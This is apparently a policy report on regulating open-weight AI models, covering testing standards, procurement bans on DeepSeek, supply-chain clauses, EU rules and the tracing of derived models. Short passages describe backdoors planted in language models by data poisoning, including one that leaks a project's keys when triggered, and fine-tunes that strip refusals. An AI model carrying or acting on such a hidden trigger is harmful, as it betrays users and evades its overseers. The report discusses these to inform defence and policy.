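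Anthropic also wants the same rule for open and closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this position in July 2026, after critics accused the company of seeking a ban on open models to protect its business. Amodei denied this and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would require this while exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks testing, rather than assumption, should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

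Amodei ranks the misuse of models in cyber or biological attacks as his second concern, behind the danger that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States. In biology, he worries that attackers would have a strong advantage even if defenders had the same model, because an attacker might quickly turn its advice into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He also thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would be pointless, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Testing would have to be global, including in China. He thinks that may be possible for biological weapons, since they threaten China too.

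Applying the same tests to open and closed models could still in effect ban the open release of frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by a self-described neutral blogger, points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities but did not say what should happen to the others. A closed model with hacking abilities could pass if its developer kept them behind filters, but the developer of an open model would have to remove them, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

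### The case against

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organizations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. More than 70 companies eventually signed, including Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

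Hugging Face had learned this from experience the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff asked leading closed models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model it could run on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without someone else's filters. It does not settle whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, and Amodei thinks they are at least as likely to gain less.

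The letter's signatories oppose bans and "premature restrictions" but favor rigorous evaluation, so they are closer to Anthropic's position than the quarrel suggests. They disagree mainly over the burden of proof. Anthropic wants developers of the most capable models to test for danger before they publish. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would in many cases come after publication, when a developer cannot take the model back. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a bad rule when the harm could be as large as a pandemic, but it is much easier to defend for spam or insecure code.

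Defenders of open models also say that regulators should count only the harm a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that this "marginal" risk, relative to closed models and other existing technology, is the right measure. Blocking a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download would make little sense. But if developers compare each release only with the last one, the level of risk they accept can keep rising. If each of ten releases helps an attacker 5 percent more than the one before, the total increase is about 63 percent, even though no single step looks large. Özcan and her co-authors criticize OpenAI's comparison as a moving target for this reason. OpenAI also had a fixed limit, the "High" threshold, and a standard would need both a marginal comparison and a fixed limit.

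Openness also lets outsiders find faults that a company might miss or hide. In 2025 the US government's testing center found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open, resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any of DeepSeek's models. So a model's safety depends on its developer's care as well as on whether the weights are published. Inspection still has limits. As few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a hidden behavior that even someone with the entire model may never find.

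Safety tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how much a country benefits from having more than three or four companies in control of AI. If a testing body alone decides on releases, it will probably ignore that benefit. A body with a broader mandate, such as a legislature, has to decide how much risk the benefit justifies.

### Who can afford to comply

Rules for open models can also protect large companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) warns that restricting access may favor big AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalizing open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Part of the concern is the fixed cost of compliance, since an evaluation costs about the same whether the developer earns billions from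 the model or gives it away.

How much the cost of evaluation matters depends on how large a model must be before the standard requires one. Maiwald and colleagues price an H100 at $4 an hour. At that price, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $220 million if the chips run at half speed. An evaluation costing $2 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, would add less than 1 percent. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $8 million at the same price, so the same evaluation would add nearly a quarter. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small models from a standard, but not to exempt the largest ones. If volunteers managed to train a model that large, they might need a public body to test it for them.

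Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies like Anthropic stand to benefit if regulators scrutinize open models more closely. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. OpenAI, which releases both kinds of model, was warning policymakers about powerful open models the same week it joined the letter defending them.

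### The same limit with different evidence

Much of the dispute depends on whether "the same standard" means the same duties or the same limit on harm. If it means the same duties, every open-weight model fails, even a harmless one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw it. Under the same limit on harm, developers could show compliance in different ways. A closed developer would show that its filters and monitoring stop outsiders from using a dangerous ability. An open-weight developer would show that the model lacks the ability even after tampering, or that restoring it would cost more than a likely attacker could pay.

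A regulator might, for example, decide that an attacker with $10,000 must not be able to get serious help with a biological weapon. A small model that has too little relevant information to help anyone would pass, and its developer would not have to monitor it afterwards. A powerful model whose only safeguard was filtered training data could fail if that safeguard was as cheap to undo as those in the protein models. The limit would be stricter for open models only where the danger was real, which is the fairest form of equal treatment. It would also require an agreed tampering test, which does not exist yet.

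Özcan and her co-authors suggest tiers rather than a plain yes or no, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For some future models, only verified users could have the weights. This would still help hospitals and universities that need to keep their data on their own machines. It would not satisfy people who value open models because they can use them without anyone's permission, and a single leak would make the weights public.

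### Legal protection in exchange for releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes rewarding companies for safe releases. The leading American companies want an antitrust safe harbor, a promise that the government will not treat their cooperation against security threats and model theft as illegal collusion. To claim it, a company would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers would then have an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek that they could plan around. American companies now publish open models irregularly and can stop at any time.

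The plan gives companies a reason to accept outside testing without a general licensing law, but its regular release date is a weakness because it puts pressure on evaluators to approve something by then. The released model also has to be strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the company's best methods. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, and it will get narrower if open models become dangerous faster than researchers learn to make safeguards last. The reward works only for companies that want to cooperate with their competitors, so a university or a volunteer project would have no reason to accept the plan.

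## How do buyers' requirements reach the open models inside a product?

Developers who give their models away can often ignore a regulator's licenses and rewards, but many of the companies that build on those models must answer to their customers. A large customer can refuse to buy unless the seller meets a standard, and can require the seller to get its own suppliers to promise to meet it too.

### How the duty travels

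Suppose a government agency may buy an AI office assistant only if it contains no model from a certain developer. The agency writes this condition into its contract with the company that sells the assistant. The seller buys the assistant's search function from another company, so it adds a flow-down clause to its contract with that supplier. The clause requires the supplier to meet the condition and to put the same clause in its own supply contracts. These suppliers have no agreement with the government, but they accept the clause because their customers would otherwise buy elsewhere.

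Customers then need to know whether the suppliers' promises are true. The cheapest evidence is an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it complies. An audit is stronger evidence, but it costs more and the supplier has to let the auditors in. If a supplier will not answer, a cautious customer replaces the component. The arrangement depends on this threat of exclusion, which works only on suppliers that want the sale.

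### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. It published the order on 20 October. DHS acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which lets a council of agencies investigate a supplier and recommend action against it. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can appeal an order to a federal court. The government issued its first order under this law only in September 2025, against a Swiss security company.

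Agencies must keep DeepSeek and its affiliates out of every purchasing channel, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. The removal duty also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). These can include software from an American company that has never dealt with DeepSeek. Agencies can request exceptions, for example to protect a critical function, and the government's cybersecurity agency decides each request, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

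DHS's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its downloadable weights. The department warned that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government has wide access, and that the app collects personal details and whatever users type. A contractor that runs the weights on its own servers normally sends DeepSeek nothing. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in the iPhone app. DHS named no other Chinese developer, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so a supplier could comply by switching to Alibaba's Qwen.

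### From the contractor to a third-party product

A standard contract clause passes the agency's duty on to the contractor. Under FAR's *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), part of the rulebook for US government purchasing, a contractor may not supply a banned product or use one to perform the contract. It must check the government's online list of orders at least every three months. If a new order could affect its supplies, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for any information it already has about whether it supplied or used a banned product, but it does not have to conduct an audit.

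A contractor that finds such a product must report the product, its supplier and any steps already taken to limit the risk within three business days. Within another ten business days, it must describe how it had tried to keep the product out and what it will do differently. The three days start when the contractor identifies the product or hears about it from a subcontractor, so a contractor that never learns of the product doesn't have to report it. If DHS issues an order after the agency has invited bids, the ban applies to that contract only once the agency adds it, but the contractor must still make the inquiry and the report.

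The contractor must put the substance of the clause into all its subcontracts, even those for ordinary commercial software, and can leave out only the quarterly check. The law firm Wiley confirms in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that the inquiry covers subcontractors' products and third-party products created using DeepSeek.

Suppose a contractor runs a help line for a civilian agency, and its subcontractor summarizes the calls with a tool that a small software company made by fine-tuning a DeepSeek model. The tool almost certainly counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations". If the company mentions DeepSeek in its sales documents, the subcontractor should find the reference and tell the contractor, which then has three business days to report. But the company may have started from a renamed derivative and might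 not know that it came from DeepSeek. The subcontractor could then search its records honestly, find nothing and comply with the inquiry rule while the model stayed in use.

The wording could also cover tools built on Rakuten AI 3.0, which is itself built on DeepSeek V3, and programs that contain no model but were written with DeepSeek's help. Careful contractors will probably ask their suppliers about both, whether or not DHS would ever enforce the order in such cases.

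The chain of contracts ends with the software company, which downloaded the weights under an open license and signed no purchase contract with the developer that could include the clause. This gap hardly matters for this order, which aims to keep DeepSeek out. It would matter to a buyer that wanted an open-weight developer to do something, such as test a model for hacking abilities.

### Civilian, defense and private buyers

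The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders banning DeepSeek. The civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The defense order applies to contracts that a defense office awards, and the civilian order applies to most others. The Department of Agriculture might therefore have to reject the call-summary tool while the Army could still accept it. A supplier that sells to both will probably build one version that meets the broader order. The defense and intelligence orders give no reasons, so suppliers can't easily guess what officials might ban next.

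The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Federal contractors may also use it for work unrelated to their government contracts. When the clause was new, National Law Review pointed out that it bans use in performing the contract, while the ban on the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE can disqualify a company for using their equipment elsewhere in its business.

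### Duties that follow the data

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, tried to bind model developers through contracts and then largely gave up. Its first draft clause, in March 2026, banned AI components from foreign developers. The June draft dropped that ban but passed duties down the entire supply chain, including to developers who had not signed the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

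Nvidia objected that open publishers could not meet such duties and would be excluded from government work (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, did not want to be held responsible for models it does not control. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

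GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. A contractor now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An open-weight developer that only posts model weights handles no such data, so it has no duties under the clause. The contractor remains responsible for the model even if someone else made it, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It must vet its subcontractors, but may rely on attestations and existing audit reports to do so. It must also give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and report incidents that affect government data within 72 hours. A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can meet these requirements without the developer's help.

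The contractor may have more trouble with another duty, since the developer may be the only one with the necessary information. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the contractor must disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

GSA made an exception for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors need not pass down the clause's terms on foreign origin and control for these models, but weights-only models are not exempt. The exception will therefore help projects like OLMo more than Llama or Qwen. It also gives developers who hope for government users a reason to publish their training data.

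### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar approach for most products that contain software, whether the buyer is a ministry or a household. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, design the product to address them, and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the components the product uses directly.

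The Act reaches open-source software through these manufacturers, without requiring maintainers to sign anything. A company that builds an open-source component into its product must do due diligence on the component. If the company finds a flaw in it, it must tell the maintainer, address the flaw in its own product and share any code it wrote as a fix.

When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, open-source foundations feared that volunteers would have a manufacturer's duties. Legislators responded by creating a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organization, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer.

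| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward | Volunteer who earns nothing from the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Secure design, risk assessment, fixes and a bill of materials | A written security policy and cooperation with authorities | None |
| Reporting | A first warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident | Exploited flaws in software it helps develop, and severe incidents in its development systems | None |
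| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

Under the Act, manufacturers must start reporting on 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those of stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

There is therefore little evidence of how the Act will affect volunteers. In a survey that the Linux Foundation published in 2025, most respondents knew little or nothing about the Act, and many manufacturers said they passively relied on open-source projects for security fixes. The large foundations have been preparing since 2024, when the Eclipse Foundation and others formed a working group on compliance, but small projects have no staff for this work.

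Small projects can expect more security questions from companies that use their software. In January 2022, after researchers had found a serious flaw in the logging software Log4j, a large company sent a list of such questions to Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the free data-transfer tool curl. It wanted answers within 24 hours, although it had never paid him anything. Stenberg offered to answer once the company signed a support contract. The Act gives manufacturers a legal reason to send such requests but no right to a reply. It also allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programs for open-source software, so that one check of a component could serve every manufacturer that uses it, though somebody would have to pay for the check.

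### Could AI standards copy it?

The division of labor would suit AI fairly well. A company that sells an AI product would be responsible for the model inside it. A foundation that supports an open model would have to keep a written safety policy, report serious faults and cooperate with regulators, but it would not face a fine that could bankrupt it.

The AI Act only partly addresses this. Once its delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that builds such a system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers specifying the information and help they will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool on a free open-weight model may therefore need an agreement with a developer who gains nothing by signing it. A steward category for models could replace that agreement with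 public documentation.

Repairs to a model would be harder to share than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines, rewrite them and send the correction to the maintainer. A model's tendency to give dangerous advice is spread across billions of weights. A company can train the tendency out of its own copy or filter the answers, but the developer may be unable to combine that change with everyone else's. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it may not cover a file of weights published on its own.

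A steward also has to be a legal entity, so volunteers who trained a model together without a foundation would have no duties, and product makers would have to do all the checking. Leaving the checking to product makers is acceptable for faults that hurt a product's customers. It does little when the user is the attacker, such as someone building a weapon with a model's help, because the Act protects users from attackers.

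### Supplier controls and AI bills of materials

Companies can also take on supplier checks voluntarily by adopting the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Under the supplier controls in its annex, a company needs a process to ensure that what it gets from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it has to settle which party is responsible for what. The auditor who certifies the company examines this process and does not visit the model's developer. A company can therefore build on an open-weight model and keep its certificate if it has good reasons for trusting the model and a plan for dealing with faults. The standard is easy to use with open models but puts almost no pressure on the people who publish them.

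The checks would be faster with an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software inside a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. A useful entry includes the model's exact version and license, the model it was derived from, and a digital fingerprint of its file. After an order like the one against DeepSeek, a contractor with complete lists could search them for one name instead of writing to every supplier.

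The lists depend on what suppliers know and disclose. If the first person to rename a derived model leaves out the original, every later list will omit it too. Honest mistakes also add up. If each of five suppliers in a chain has a 90 percent chance of passing on a model's origin correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the buyer receives the correct information only about 59 percent of the time.

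### The House committees' investigation

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees compared the problem with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. Engineers could find that equipment, but a model is harder to trace because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

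The committees examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Figures for the whole economy are less certain. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports the committees' warning that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because the data exclude models that companies run on their own machines. But the data also exclude customers who buy closed models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could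 instead overstate open-weight models' share.

Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A company will give up a saving of that size only for a customer worth more to it, and DoorDash's customers are mostly individual consumers, who are each worth far less.

Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No law requires Cursor to phase them out. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, is a major federal contractor and develops its own Grok models, so it has commercial as well as political reasons to switch.

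The committees want Congress and the administration to go much further than the DeepSeek order. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for documenting models' origins. The recommendations would also bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work. Contractors would then have to check for models derived from Qwen, Kimi and every other Chinese family, which would make the "reasonable inquiry" a much bigger job. An inquiry limited to information a company already has would probably miss many of these models.

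### Checks by the business that runs the model

Microsoft and Nvidia assume that an open model's publisher will not help the businesses that use it. In joint guidance summarized in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn that these businesses may have to supply the safety and security controls that a closed model's provider would normally handle. They recommend filtering requests and answers, restricting access, keeping people in charge of important decisions and watching for newly reported flaws. These controls work even if the developer is unknown, but a small business may have no one who can run them.

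The guidance also advises businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A publisher can sign a model file cryptographically so that anyone who downloads it can check that it matches the original. The check fails if even one weight has changed. The guidance recommends that businesses record an unsigned model as an open risk.

Tests alone can miss tampering. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger made it disclose a project's passwords and keys. A signature would have shown that this file differed from Alibaba's. It would not reveal a backdoor planted by the original publisher, and a signature on a derived model proves only who signed that version.

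DoorDash already works this way. It told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic fingerprints, accepts only secure file formats and treats everything a model produces as untrusted. The approach also suits Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter defending open weights and prefer duties on the businesses that use a model to duties on its publisher.

### Refusals, false answers and users without customers

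An unpaid maintainer can decline to attest to anything, as Stenberg did. The buyer can then pay for the work, do the checks itself or choose another component. A bank can afford any of these. A small company may replace the volunteer's model with one from a large developer with a compliance department, even if the volunteer's is safer. A standard can limit such replacements by accepting the buyer's own tests in place of the maintainer's signature.

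False attestations are harder to deal with. An American contractor that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, but a supplier that repeats a false statement in good faith isn't knowingly lying. Investigators would also need to show that a product contains a particular model, which is difficult when they can see only the product's answers. They might learn more from an employee who reports the company, or from a file that still has the model's original name.

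People who run a model for themselves have no customers who could refuse to buy. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. In September and October 2026, an intruder broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the intruder used a free hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

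## Who is responsible for a model derived from another model?

Orders and contracts usually name a model or its developer, but a product often contains a copy that someone else has modified. The legal question is whether that copy is a new model, for which the modifier is responsible, or still the original. The European Commission and the US Senate's Armed Services Committee have given nearly opposite answers. Under the Commission's guidance, almost nobody who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. Under the committee's bill, a model made from a listed Chinese one would stay on the list no matter how many people had modified it.

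### Four ways to make a derived model

A short fine-tune can teach a model Portuguese legal terms or remove its refusals, and both may take about the same amount of computing.

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Nearly every number in the file changes, but the model behaves almost as it did before.

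Merging often means averaging several models' weights, which involves no training. Simple averaging requires models with the same architecture, and in practice it usually works only if they descend from the same base model.

In distillation, the "student" model learns only from the answers of its "teacher" and gets none of the teacher's weights, so it can be much smaller and have a different architecture.

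No simple test of sameness works for all four. A regulator who compared files number by number would treat a compressed copy as a new model. Comparing behavior would avoid that mistake, but a student model can behave much like its teacher without sharing any of its weights, and a model with its refusals removed may behave differently from the original only when someone asks for something dangerous.

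### The one-third rule

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose models in July and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), formally adopted them in November. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the "provider" of the changed model, the AI Act's term for the party responsible for it, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since these effects are hard to measure, the Commission uses training compute as an indicator. A modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

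For a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is:

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose that this model has 300 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on about 16.7 trillion tokens. A company fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of its own documents, which is a lot of text for one company. That takes:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The company's fine-tune used less than a five-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the cutoff. On H100s at $4 an hour, running at half speed, the fine-tune costs about $4,000, while reaching the cutoff would cost about $22 million. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, reaching the cutoff would mean training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or about 5.6 trillion.

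The Commission chose a relative cutoff because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed cutoff would have been easier to cross with large models.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original counts as posing systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. This can make a big difference for smaller models. Apertus 70B took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁴ for modifiers who know that figure and 60 times lower for those who don't. Developers can therefore help modifiers by publishing the number of training tokens, since anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters and estimate the training compute from the two numbers.

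A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

None of this applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later training by that developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. If Moonshot fine-tunes Kimi, for example, it remains responsible for the result, whereas an outsider who runs the same training usually takes on none of a provider's duties.

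### What the cutoff misses

The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result stays far below the cutoff. The Commission justifies the cutoff partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee smaller modifications and allow for them before release. That is a reasonable demand on a large company, which can run tampering tests, but it applies only to models that pose systemic risk. For other models, the AI Act's rules for models require neither the developer nor the modifier to test for danger.

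The rule also leaves a gap when several people modify a model in turn. A base model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If an outsider continues its training with another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. But the outsider has added only 31 percent of the original compute, which is less than a third, and the base developer never trained a model that large. On a plain reading, nobody owes the safety duties. A second outsider could then add the same amount of training.

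The Commission could close this gap case by case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the change is significant. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission tells modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed one third, so it would have trouble treating a modifier who stayed below that figure as a provider without warning.

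Responsibility for merged models is even less clear. When developers calculate a model's training compute to see whether it poses systemic risk, they must include the compute used to train any weights they merged into it. Merging two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would then produce a model of 1.2 × 10²⁵, over the threshold, although averaging the weights takes almost no compute. But if the merged model counts as a modification of one parent, the person who made it used far less than a third of that parent's training compute. The guidelines do not settle which view applies, or whether a base model that both parents share counts twice. Hobbyists routinely merge models, and few will have considered the question.

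When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts toward the student's training compute unless those answers are publicly available, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. The student therefore does not inherit the teacher's legal status. Its developer may still have more duties than someone who fine-tunes a far more powerful model, because the student is a new model, and its developer is an ordinary provider if the student is large and general enough.

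The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion, but it expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. It also says its approach may change. For now, the rule lets thousands of small companies adapt models without a compliance department, as the Commission intended.

### Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill

American law already bans one developer's models from the Defense Department by name. Section 1532 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 covers DeepSeek, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes it as the first statutory ban on specific foreign AI products. Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defense bill for fiscal 2027, would add ten Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and 01.AI. (The bill calls one of them "Mistral-rival Minimax",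 which looks like a leftover from somebody's notes.)

It would also add every "derivative model" of the listed companies' AI. A model is a derivative if its weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model. The definition covers fine-tuning, quantization (a form of compression), distillation, merging and any other adaptation technique, with no minimum amount of compute. A company that fine-tuned Qwen for an afternoon would have a derivative of an Alibaba model, and so would anyone who fine-tuned that version, because most of the weights would still come from Alibaba.

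The chain could weaken only where the Chinese contribution stopped being "material", a word the bill does not define. The missing definition hardly matters for a fine-tune, which starts from a full set of Chinese weights, but it matters a great deal for training data. If Qwen generated 2 percent of the text used to train an American model, lawyers could argue either way about whether that was material. The developer might not know the text came from Qwen, since people post AI-written text all over the internet.

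The bill would also define a "covered artificial intelligence company" to include any entity, wherever it is based, that provides a derivative of a model from a company based in China. Anysphere, whose coding model is based on Kimi, would fit the definition, so its owner SpaceX would have another good reason to replace Kimi.

Section 1652 would give officials some of the information they need to enforce this. The Defense Department could not sign, renew or extend a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first supplied a machine-readable bill of materials and could deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The bill of materials would list each model's supplier, version, license, origin and "lineage", along with a reference for checking the file's integrity.

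All this is still a proposal, and Section 1651 could change or disappear before the bill becomes law. The Armed Services Committee reported the bill on 15 June 2026. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed in the Senate, by 50 votes to 46, and on 22 July the House passed its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defense budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

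| Method | What reaches the new model | EU guidance | Section 1651 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Almost all of the original, slightly changed | Modifier is responsible only above one third of the original compute | Derivative |
| Compression | The same weights, stored less precisely | Modifier is almost never responsible | Derivative |
| Merging | A blend of the parents' weights | Unclear | Derivative if the listed parent's share is material |
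| Distillation | What the teacher's answers convey | Student is a new model with its own provider | Derivative if the teacher's share is material |

The two rules differ so much partly because they have different purposes. The Commission is assigning duties, such as documentation and risk assessment, and would overwhelm small developers if it assigned them to everyone who modified a model. The Senate committee wants to keep certain products out of one department, which does not affect a modifier who does not sell to it. An international regime could borrow from both. Recording a model's parent takes a minute, so the regime could reasonably require it of everyone who publishes a derived model. Testing is expensive, and the duty to test should depend on whether the change makes the model more dangerous, which neither rule measures.

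### What happens to licenses and records in practice

Model hosts already let people record a model's parent and license, and two studies from 2025 examined what happens to these records. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, linking each fine-tuned model to its parent. They then compared the traits of parent models with those of their descendants.

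Derived models tended to have more permissive licenses than the models they came from, or "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who shares a changed version to use the same terms. These license changes often violated the original model's license. The pages describing the models also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text, so a warning about a model's weaknesses can disappear within a few generations even if nobody means to hide it.

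*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed the chain further, into finished software, by auditing the licenses of 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by relicensing under permissive ones. The researchers also built a prototype that checks license terms automatically and could resolve 86.4 percent of the conflicts they found in applications. A routine check would therefore probably catch many of these failures, though someone has to run it and act on the result.

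Both studies rely on what people chose to record publicly, so they miss derived models whose uploaders hide the parent and those that companies run privately. They measured licenses and descriptions, and no comparable count exists for safety duties. Developers would probably meet safety duties no more reliably, since keeping a license notice takes far less effort than repeating a safety test.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

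Even a large company's flagship model can be built on a model that its buyers do not expect. Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration files showed that it was derived from DeepSeek V3. Geniac, the Japanese government's AI program, partly funded the model. Homeland Security News Wire reports that another Geniac-funded model, from the company Abeja, is built on Qwen.

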